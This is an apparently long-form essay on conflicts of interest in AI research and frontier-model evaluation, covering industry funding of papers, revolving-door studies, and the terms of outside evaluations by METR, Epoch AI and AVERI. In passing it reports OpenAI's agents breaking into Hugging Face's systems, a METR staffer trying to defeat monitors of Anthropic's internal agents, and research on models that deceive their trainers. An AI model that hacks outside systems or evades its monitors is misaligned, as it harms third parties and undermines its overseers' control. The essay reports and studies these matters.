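*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) uses acknowledgements to identify industry funding. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences up to 2022, of which roughly 10% acknowledged company funding. This method will miss funding that authors forgot to mention, as well as help such as free computing power.

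| Funding acknowledged | Median citations | Average age of the work cited |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 86 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 44 | 4.92 years |
| None | 10 | 5.03 years |

The difference in citations is large, but funding type explains very little of why one paper gets more citations than another. Gnewuch and Ruas find a correlation of 0.133, which means that funding type accounts for about 1.8% of the variation in citations (the square of the correlation), not the 13.3% they report.

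The paper's full title also attributes "greater insularity" and "larger recency bias" to company-funded research, but the evidence for both is weak. Company-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, by two percentage points, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each had an even stronger tendency to cite their own kind. Company-funded papers also cited work that was on average only about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cited.

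In an older study, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among those whose history they could establish, 52% had received a grant or award from a large technology company, and 84% had some financial tie, which could be as slight as a student internship. They found too little information about 119 of the professors to tell. The true share with any tie therefore lies between 47%, if none of those 119 had one, and 91%, if all of them did.

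Researchers who were especially worried about company funding of professors who had published on AI ethics reported that 58% of those with known funding had received company money. But the figure for all AI professors in their data was also 58%, so the companies don't seem to have singled out the ones who wrote about ethics.

Abdalla and Abdalla admit that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because technology has brought large benefits that cigarettes have not and its harms are harder to trace to individual people. They do not claim that technology companies fund academics to mislead the public, since they have no documents to prove it. Their closest evidence is Google's leaked instruction to its own scientists to "strike a positive tone", but that was meant for employees, not professors with grants. They also point out that Google once dismissed critical research because its rival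 Oracle had funded the group behind it, so Google evidently accepts that funding can be a reason for suspicion.

Undisclosed ties probably matter most when academics advise governments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses an article by 17 researchers who argued that far-reaching AI regulation should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI firms, had company roles that the article did not mention. A note was later added that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them. Casper and colleagues disagree with the article's position, so they had a motive to look for such ties. The argument may still be right, but a legislator would want to know about those company roles.

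### Influence, selection or access

Companies can change the balance of research in a field without persuading any researcher to study a different question. Suppose 100 researchers study misinformation. Half ask why people share it, half ask how a platform's design spreads it, and each researcher publishes one paper a year. A company then gives grants to 20 researchers in the first half, who hire assistants and publish three papers each. The first half now publishes 90 papers a year and the second half still publishes 50, so the share of papers about users rises from 50% to 64%.

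Philosophers of science use the term "industrial selection" for companies funding scientists whose methods already tend to favor their products. In their 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from heart medicine. Drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to make certain drugs look safe and effective, and some of those scientists became leaders of the field, partly because of the funding. Counts of researchers' industry ties can't be used to distinguish this kind of selection from funding that changes what a researcher wants to study. The result for the public is much the same, since the same question is neglected in both cases.

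Ability probably explains much of the extra attention. Companies prefer to work with successful scientists, whose papers would attract citations even without the money. In AI, companies also produce widely used tools. Researchers cite Meta's paper on PyTorch, a popular programming library, when they mention using it. Authors with six prominent papers nearly always have company ties, perhaps partly because they have had longer careers and more invitations.

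To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare scientists who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see whether their topics later diverged. But the companies hold the lists of unsuccessful applicants. Drug research has an advantage because scientists can compare trials of the same drug with different sponsors. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) calls for similar comparisons of social media studies with and without industry involvement.

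Such comparisons will be difficult where only the company has the data. Heiss and Freiling point out that scientists can usually study a food or a drug without its maker's help, but not the algorithm behind a social media feed. Independent researchers therefore tend to use different methods from those who work with a platform, and a difference in results may come from the methods. For example, an experiment in which people leave Facebook for six weeks can't undo the effects of ten years of use, regardless of who funds the study.

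AI researchers are in a somewhat better position. Anyone can question a public chatbot and publish its answers, or examine an open model in detail without the developer's permission. But the company keeps the records of what millions of people ask its chatbot and how their use changes over time. A professor who wants to know whether chatbots make their users more isolated or worse at their jobs can survey volunteers, but she would probably need the company's permission to gather evidence on the scale of the Facebook experiments.

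## How the prospect of a job affects experts who stay outside

A researcher with no contract or grant from an AI company may still hope to work there in two years. That hope gives her a reason not to annoy the company now, even if nobody promises or threatens anything. Economists have studied this problem among officials and analysts who later join the firms they deal with, a move critics call the revolving door. Their results conflict, partly because someone who wants a better job can also try to earn it by doing her current one very well.

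### Caution or rigour

Suppose a safety researcher at a university thinks that a job at an AI company would be worth $1 million more to her, over her career, than staying where she is. She has found a serious weakness in the company's model and is deciding how bluntly to write about it. The effect on her prospects is:

expected gain or loss = change in the chance of a job × extra value of the job

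If a blunt report cuts her chance of a job from 10% to 8%, it costs her $20,000 on average. If the company's engineers admire the report and her chance rises to 12%, she gains $20,000 on average. Higher pay at AI companies increases both amounts, so we can't tell from pay alone whether she will be more cautious or more rigorous.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) base the case for caution on the idea that people avoid aggravating someone they are about to ask for an important favour. In the rival view, which deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) call the "human capital" hypothesis in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, firms hire reviewers for their expertise, so reviewers have a reason to learn more, work harder and show how tough they can be.

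Economist Elisabeth Kempf expresses the second view as an equation in a 2017 draft of *The Job Rating Game*, her study of credit analysts:

C′(*e*) = p′(*e*) × ΔEU

Here *e* is the analyst's effort, C′ is the cost to her of a little more effort, p′ is how much that extra effort raises her chance of a better job, and ΔEU is how much better off the job would make her. She keeps adding effort until the two sides of the equation are equal. But if employers reward leniency, *e* could also stand for leniency, and the same equation would predict worse reviewing.

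### Patent examiners and their future law firms

The strongest evidence for caution comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether inventors get patents, and many of them leave for the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann put an examiner's pay after two years at roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. The cover sheet on the office's letters prominently names the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

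Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million patent applications, from late 2001 to 2015, to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't choose easy applications from firms they like. This let the researchers test whether examiners treated the firms that later hired them differently from other firms, after allowing for each firm's usual success rate.

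Patent examiners granted their future employers' applications 8.5 percentage points more often, and the average grant rate was 63%. Less strict versions of the comparison produced differences of up to 11.9 points.

The prospect of a job seems to explain this leniency better than the possibility that examiners came to admire firms that wrote good applications and then went to work there. Examiners were also about 5 points more lenient towards other firms in their future employer's postcode, where they might just as well have found work. The leniency averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, and admiration for good applications should not depend on the economy. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office didn't.

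The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21–27% less often. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal, because a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

### Credit analysts who join companies they rated

Credit analysts judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and some later go to work for a company they rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings to estimate what these analysts' ratings would otherwise have been. Before switching jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, which became less informative. The researchers found no sign that the same analysts inflated other companies' ratings.

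Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings. If ratings followed a bell curve, that would move a company from the middle to above about 54% of the others. The largest gap between the two sides in the experiment on forensic psychologists was more than eight times as big.

### Reviewers who did better work before they left

DeHaan and colleagues found the opposite pattern among trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. They judged a lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

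Lawyers who left for law firms had won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but their cases were no more or less likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. Those who joined firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of the researchers' scale of specialisation, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

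But on a few measures, lawyers bound for specialist firms showed signs of leniency if they worked in Washington or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. The larger problem is that the SEC does not release data on people it investigated but never charged. A lawyer who wanted to please a firm could do so more discreetly by dropping a case than by asking for a small penalty in open court. DeHaan and colleagues tried to get round this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which would be hard to drop, and found no sign of leniency there. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog that had criticised the SEC's revolving door, told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that a single study could track every way in which job prospects might affect the agency. Several years later, Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*,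 still described the research on SEC staff as inconclusive.

It is easier to judge whether a credit rating was accurate than whether a prosecutor was tough enough. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and the 24,406 ratings they gave to securitised products (bundles of loans sold to investors) between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected ratings that no longer seemed right, so the size of the corrections shows how accurate each analyst had been.

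About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold such products. Kempf compared analysts who rated similar products at the same time. Those who were one standard deviation more accurate were 78% more likely to get such a job, a rise of 5.5 percentage points on a base of about 7% in any one period.

Some of that may be talent, which banks would notice even if the analyst made no extra effort. To isolate effort, Kempf looked at how each analyst's accuracy changed when a move to a bank became more likely, for example because banks were hiring more. A one-standard-deviation rise in that likelihood improved accuracy by 38–44%. She concludes that a broad ban on such moves could make ratings worse.

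But Kempf also found that analysts did favours for banks. Optimism about a particular bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire an analyst, though optimism in general did not improve her prospects. Analysts' ratings of their future employers' products also became less accurate in the last year before they left, according to ProMarket.

### Why the studies disagree

Kempf's 2017 draft offers an explanation that fits all four studies. Researchers who compare reviewers who left for industry with those who didn't tend to find that the ones who left did better work, while researchers who look at how reviewers treated the specific firm that hired them tend to find leniency. The same reviewer can do better work in general and still be lenient toward a future employer. Even in the patent data, examiners who later joined law firms granted patents that received 6–9% more citations than those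 their colleagues granted, except when the applicant was a firm they might join.

The damage done by the hope of a job therefore depends on how often reviewers judge the firms they want to join. This was fairly rare for Kempf's analysts, who were almost four times as likely to move in the near future to a bank whose products they were not rating as to one whose products they were. A reputation for accuracy was therefore worth more to them than a favour to one bank. Such conflicts are probably more common in AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Someone who tests those models and then moves into industry may well join a company whose work she has judged. In this respect she is closer to a patent examiner than to an analyst at Moody's.

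The effect of a possible job also depends on who a harsh finding hurts. When an SEC lawyer wins large damages, the accused company pays, and the law firm that might hire the lawyer loses little. The firm may even gain, because companies that fear the SEC need good defence lawyers. But an AI company that hires a critic is hiring someone who embarrassed it directly.

A reviewer can also show skill and leniency at once. The Cato Institute's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a brief on the patent study, compares this to an academic referee who describes a paper's weaknesses with great sophistication and then dismisses them. An AI evaluator could similarly document a clever way around a model's safeguards and then conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, which would show the company that she is both skilled and easy to work with.

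There is reason to expect the prospect of a job to encourage rigour in AI as well. Companies need people who can find flaws before users do, and a researcher who has broken a well-defended model has shown that skill. If she plays down a flaw that anyone with access to the model can reproduce, she also risks looking incompetent when somebody else finds it. As with payment, this pressure is weaker for judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a company's safety plan is adequate.

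A researcher with several possible employers could please one company by criticising another, so having more options would not make her reviews balanced. Kempf's draft cites a 2014 study by Lourie of stock analysts who went to work for companies they had covered. The analysts became more optimistic about their future employers and more pessimistic about other firms.

### What AI researchers say about their own field

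The evidence for AI is testimony, because there is no study like these four. The most direct testimony comes from Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School and a critic of undisclosed company roles in AI policy. He told Tiku that just knowing tech companies are hiring can narrow researchers' agendas and policy recommendations. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said most people on that floor had some idea of "a future in which they work for Anthropic".

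Casper knows these people and their work, so his impression deserves some weight. But it concerns what his colleagues have in mind, and in the remarks Tiku reports, he does not describe anyone softening a finding or dropping a project. Hoping for a job at Anthropic also fits the rival hypothesis, since a student with that hope might work harder to expose weaknesses in models. His point about agendas is harder to answer. Unlike patent examiners, who must decide the applications the office gives them, an academic can avoid an awkward subject altogether, and comparing published findings would never reveal that she had considered it.

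In May 2026 Casper wrote on social media that he would never work for a Big Tech company. In the calculation above, the pledge sets his chance of a job to zero, so a harsh report can't raise or lower it. Nobody can enforce the pledge, but breaking it in public would be embarrassing. It also doesn't cover funding, and Casper told Tiku that he would be open to money that came from AI companies through a third party, because federal support for science had become uncertain. According to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, had earlier supported his doctoral work.

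He said he made the pledge because a friend who works on Capitol Hill had told him that lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some industry affiliation. This is one person's view of Congress, reported second-hand. If it is right, experts have a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies even if they never want a job there, because a tie would make politicians more willing to listen to them.

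Chandar and Frazier, of Stanford and the University of Texas, explained in September 2026 why they had decided against working for AI companies. Their argument is mainly about the power that comes with AI expertise, which they see gathering in what they call the "Silicon Tower". They write that friends and colleagues have left both universities for it. On that view, staying at a university keeps some of the expertise outside the companies.

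Their essay is good evidence that some people with the relevant skills choose to stay, but not of how the rest behave. People who publicly turn down company jobs were probably the least tempted by them. They may also be biased against the companies, just as the psychologists who would work only for the defence were most opposed to the death penalty. Caution would matter most among people who still want the job, and they have little reason to tell a reporter about it.

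Young academics move to industry far more often than older ones, so if the hope of a job makes people cautious, PhD students and young researchers should be the most affected.

### Moves between government and AI companies

Government institutes that test AI models recruit from the companies that make them. The UK AI Security Institute lists Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team, as its chief technology officer. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They bring inside knowledge of the companies, but may also tend to see problems the way their former colleagues do.

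DeHaan and colleagues checked for this among SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms, and found no systematic difference between their cases and other lawyers' cases. The sample had only 195 combinations of lawyer and case, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

People who leave an institute don't always go to a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he left DeepMind for the UK institute and calls it his favourite job to date. He says he is now leaving for family reasons to start a nonprofit that will research AI alignment. This is his own account, but where he is going is a fact, and it shows that a senior evaluator can have good options outside the companies.

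In the United States, a past job at an AI company counted against one official. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which assesses AI models. Burns started on a Monday in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration. The department's own account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), was milder. It thanked Burns and said it had decided to go in a different direction.

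His replacement, Chris Fall, came from MITRE, a technology research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall had resigned by July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over as acting director. If the anonymous account is right, the objection to Burns was less about independence in general than about a quarrel with one company. Experts who hope for a government post may then learn to avoid companies the government dislikes, and this different kind of caution is no better for oversight.

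Matt Clifford, who drafted the UK government's AI action plan and advised two prime ministers, made the best-known recent move from government to an AI company. About a year after leaving his unpaid post in Downing Street, he took a senior job at Anthropic, according to AInauten's *Architekt der britischen AI-Strategie wechselt zu Anthropic*, which summarises a Guardian report. He then resigned as chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic*, a hostile commentary, points out that the company had also recruited the former prime minister Rishi Sunak. It quotes Clifford as saying he joined because of beliefs that Anthropic "took seriously".

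Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, objected that someone who takes detailed knowledge of government policy to a private company can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* repeats this practical objection, which concerns what Clifford knows. It doesn't show that the prospect of a job at Anthropic affected his advice while he was in government, and none of the critics' arguments depends on that claim. Clifford was also a policy adviser, not a tester of models, so his case is weak evidence about evaluators.

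### What data would settle the question for AI

The obvious study would match evaluators' published findings with their later employers, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners. Researchers would record who assessed each model, the severity of the problems each evaluator reported, and where each one worked over the next five years. They would then check whether evaluators judged their future employers' models less harshly than other evaluators judged the same models. To determine whose assessments were right, they would look at flaws discovered later.

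The main difficulty is numbers. Suppose that evaluators report a serious problem in about half of their assessments, and that the hope of a job lowers this by 8.5 percentage points, the strictest estimate for patent examiners. For a difference between two shares, the rule of thumb for sample size becomes:

assessments in each group ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.085, this requires about 550 assessments by people who later joined the company and 550 by people who didn't. If the effect were 16 points, as it was for patents when the job market was strong, about 160 in each group would be enough. Many assessments also have several authors, which makes it harder to tell whose judgement an assessment reflects.

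Changes in hiring offer another test. If a company suddenly stopped recruiting and outside researchers then became more critical of it, but not of its competitors, that would be good evidence that they had been cautious while it was hiring. If the quality of reports rose whenever companies recruited heavily, that would support the alternative hypothesis that the prospect of a job encourages better work.

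Published findings would still omit reports that nobody wrote, much as the SEC data omit cases that nobody brought. A public register that listed each assessment before it started would expose some of these gaps. Data on experts' later employers are also incomplete, because they cover only the people who got a job. Someone who held back criticism for years and was then turned down for a job would count as having no ties. AI companies could identify such people from their lists of unsuccessful applicants and let independent researchers use those lists without publishing the names.

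## Who tests frontier models, and on whose terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Anyone can test it once it is on sale, but only the company that built it can give outsiders access before release, switch off its safeguards or show how its own staff use it. Third-party evaluators therefore work largely on terms that the companies accept, and those terms affect what the public learns.

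### Who pays, who grants access and who decides what to publish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is one of the best-known evaluators. The nonprofit studies the most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donors fund the work, and the companies provide access. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

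Commercial firms do related work for clients. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings and suggest improvements. Such work can be thorough, but the client picks the firm and sets the task. Anthropic has gone further and partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

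Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and similar bodies elsewhere. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists members from nine countries and the European Union. Public funding means AI companies don't pay these bodies, but it doesn't by itself give them access to models. The EU's AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand access, but government testers outside the EU mostly depend on the companies' consent. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation as a whole relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

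Government institutes can also depend on one another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's three published joint tests and found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped with the analysis. The published record does not show Kenya running a model. If Kenya disagreed with the result, it might not be able to repeat the test.

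| Type of evaluator | Who usually pays | Who grants access | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, such as METR | Donors | The company | The evaluator, after the company's redactions |
| Commercial firm | The company | The company | Depends on the contract |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Usually the company | The institute, within any agreement with the company |

The table is a simplification, because contracts differ and outsiders seldom see them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies usually negotiate each agreement separately and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

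The companies could also skip outside tests without breaking their own safety policies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and of OpenAI, which promises it "when available and feasible". The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, similarly recommends outside assessments "where appropriate".

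### METR's money and METR's access

METR has a stricter funding policy than most university departments. It hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that it hasn't charged the companies for evaluations either.

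It does accept free tokens, the units in which companies bill for the use of their models, and describes the amount as significant. In the framework they use to judge evaluators, Adan and colleagues count a charity's grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a model's maker as only partly so, because the maker can withdraw them. But Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* calls charitable funding unpredictable and too small for the work needed, and proposes that the companies pay into a common fund instead.

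METR depends on the companies more for access than for tokens, and its account of its own terms is unusually candid. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and ask about the use of AI inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.
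- No company had the right to approve the public report. Each got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.
- Each company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR noted this explicitly only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- Until it had approved some information for the report, a company could leave the project without anyone announcing it.

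The last condition makes the report hard to interpret. If six companies had joined and two had left when their private reports turned out badly, readers would have seen the same list of four participants. METR had reasons to let companies withdraw, since the project was new and they might otherwise have refused to join, but the results may therefore describe only the companies that were comfortable with them.

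METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. Such omissions are ordinary editorial decisions, and METR stands by its conclusions. But an evaluator who didn't need the companies' future cooperation might have kept a few of those claims. The hope of future access could influence evaluators much as the hope of a job could, and a ban on company money wouldn't address that.

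METR's terms with AI companies have improved. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a 2024 statement, asked people not to describe METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as audits. Those tests were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Two years after that statement, METR published a report on four companies without needing their approval. This may be partly because METR had become well known by then, so a company would lose something by refusing to work with it.

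### OpenAI and the FrontierMath test

An evaluator that sells a test to an AI company faces a different problem, as the research institute Epoch AI found with FrontierMath. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the test, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, and the announcement didn't mention OpenAI.

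On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's math test. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the test. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a user of the online forum LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and that many of the people who worked on it hadn't known.

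Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from naming its funder, or revealing that OpenAI could see much of the test, until around the launch of o3. He said that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. It had told some of them that an AI company was providing money, but hadn't done so consistently or named the company. According to TechCrunch, Carina Hong, a Stanford PhD student, said six contributors had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have exclusive access. She said most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

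Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the solutions to all but a final 50, which Epoch was still preparing and would share without solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch kept the right to test any company's models and publish the results.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI cheated, and Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score. But a company can benefit from seeing a test even if it never trains on it. If engineers know what kinds of problems the test contains, they can choose similar training material, or pick the version of a model that happens to do best. A verbal promise not to train on the test wouldn't rule out either.

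The 50 held-back solutions offer only partial protection. A model that had memorised the other answers would do far better on those 250 problems than on the 50, and Epoch would notice at once. A subtler advantage is harder to see. For a model that can really solve a quarter of the problems, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

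By the usual statistical standard, Epoch could rule out chance only if the gap exceeded about 13 points. It would usually miss an unfair gain of five points.

Epoch's right to publish proved valuable. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%. This wasn't directly comparable with the figure OpenAI had announced, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different selection of problems, and the released model wasn't the one it had tested in December. Buyers still learned from Epoch, an organisation OpenAI had paid, that the released model scored well below the announced figure.

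Epoch promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying and who would see their work. OpenAI also funded a harder set of problems that Epoch released later in 2025, but this time Epoch kept 20 of them to itself. Mathematicians who thought they were helping outsiders measure AI companies had been writing questions for one of those companies. Those who complained were in a similar position to contractors who work through data vendors without learning the client's name.

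A trial with Google's Gemini in 2026 shows how an evaluator can keep its questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the method, which AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, used to test the model on prompts that Google couldn't read:

1. Google and the evaluators approved the code for the test. The hardware then proved cryptographically that it was running this code and nothing else.
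2. AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's model went into a sealed part of a computer, where neither side could inspect the other's material.
3. AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them.

Google couldn't have prepared Gemini for those particular questions, and AVERI couldn't have copied the model. But AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence, and the public never got a safety score. The technique solves the access problem that FrontierMath had, but it doesn't settle who decides what to publish.

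### Why there are so few independent evaluators

Few people can test a frontier model well, and the companies want to employ most of them. Barnes writes that METR has to understand the latest safety research to judge the companies' arguments, so it must compete with those companies on pay to hire people who might otherwise work for them. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators who take on assessments inside the companies will pull staff away from other tests, because so few organisations are qualified.

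Some evaluators have also worked at AI companies or with their researchers. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, used to work at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research helped METR investigate OpenAI's agents in 2026. In 2024 he was the lead author of a well-known paper written with Anthropic researchers. By the standard that Bak-Coleman and colleagues applied to social media research, that collaboration would count as a tie to industry, in this case to one of OpenAI's rivals. It is also a good reason to want him on the team, because the paper was about models that deceive their trainers.

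The overlap extends to the people who write the rules for evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Epoch AI and several other organisations that test AI or might audit it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has eight authors, four of whom also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*. These contributors know the practical difficulties better than most, but they would also gain from more demand for audits. The two papers share too many authors to count as fully independent opinions.

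Shared ideas may threaten an evaluator's independence more than shared staff do. METR developed an early version of the approach in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models reach certain levels of capability. Many AI companies have since adopted policies based on it. When METR examines one of these companies, it is partly testing its own idea. If the idea has a flaw, METR and the company may both miss it.

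Shares are a more familiar conflict of interest, and they are easy to declare. AI companies pay staff partly in stock, so a researcher who leaves to become an evaluator may keep a large holding. If she has $2 million of shares and her report lowers the company's value by 3%, she loses $60,000, which could be more than she earned for the assessment. Shares in a rival would give her a reason to be harsh.

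Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between an AI company and an audit job, in either direction. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor. If an auditor owns shares in the company she audits, disclosure would let readers discount her praise, but she would still have a financial reason to give it. Making her sell the shares would remove that reason, though shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

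An outright ban on evaluators with past ties would be stricter still, but Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical and undesirable in such a small field. A more workable rule might bar evaluators only from assessing companies they have had ties to, so that a former OpenAI employee could assess Google but not OpenAI. She might still be too harsh on a competitor of her old employer, particularly if she kept her shares, so the rule would also have to cover shares in rivals of the company being assessed.

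### Working inside the companies

In most outside tests, the evaluator sends a model questions or tasks through an external interface and records its responses. This can show what the model can do, but not whether the company would notice if its own AI agents misbehaved on its computers. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR tried this at two companies in 2026.

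An Anthropic employee suggested the first pilot, which took place at the company in March. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. It was a one-off arrangement with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. METR's public report doesn't describe any formal procedure for escalating a serious concern above the people responsible for the system.

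The second pilot concerned the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that Greenblatt and two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had planned on two, but OpenAI agreed to more visits so they could clear up questions about their early drafts. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes. If all three were there every day, and the three weeks at Anthropic count as 15 working days, the two pilots came to at most 33 working days, less than seven weeks' work for one full-time inspector.

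OpenAI set the limits of the second investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside evaluators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The evaluators wrote 91 pages about how the agents behaved. OpenAI's own 37-page report covered what led up to the attack and what the company did afterwards, so the public had to rely mainly on OpenAI for an account of the company's conduct.

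One way to judge these terms is against AEF-1, a standard written before either pilot. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, and sets minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation. The table compares Adan and colleagues' summary of the standard with the work at OpenAI.

| What AEF-1 asks for | What the evaluators at OpenAI had |
|---|---|
| Freedom to put any question to the model, and ideally access to its inner workings | They couldn't question the model involved |
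| Enough computing power to explore and repeat tests | They analysed existing records, and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable |
| Enough time for a thorough assessment | Six days on site |
| Control over scope, methods and the presentation of results | OpenAI chose the dates under review and could redact non-public information |
| Openness about methods | A detailed account of methods, evidence and limits |

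AEF-1 is meant for evaluations in general, and an urgent investigation of one incident may not need to meet all of its conditions. The comparison still shows that the evaluators did well on openness about their methods, the condition that depended mostly on them, but fell short where they needed something from OpenAI.

The Forum has since added conditions for embedded work. Evaluators should have full editorial control, declare and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the company. Their pay should not depend on what they find.

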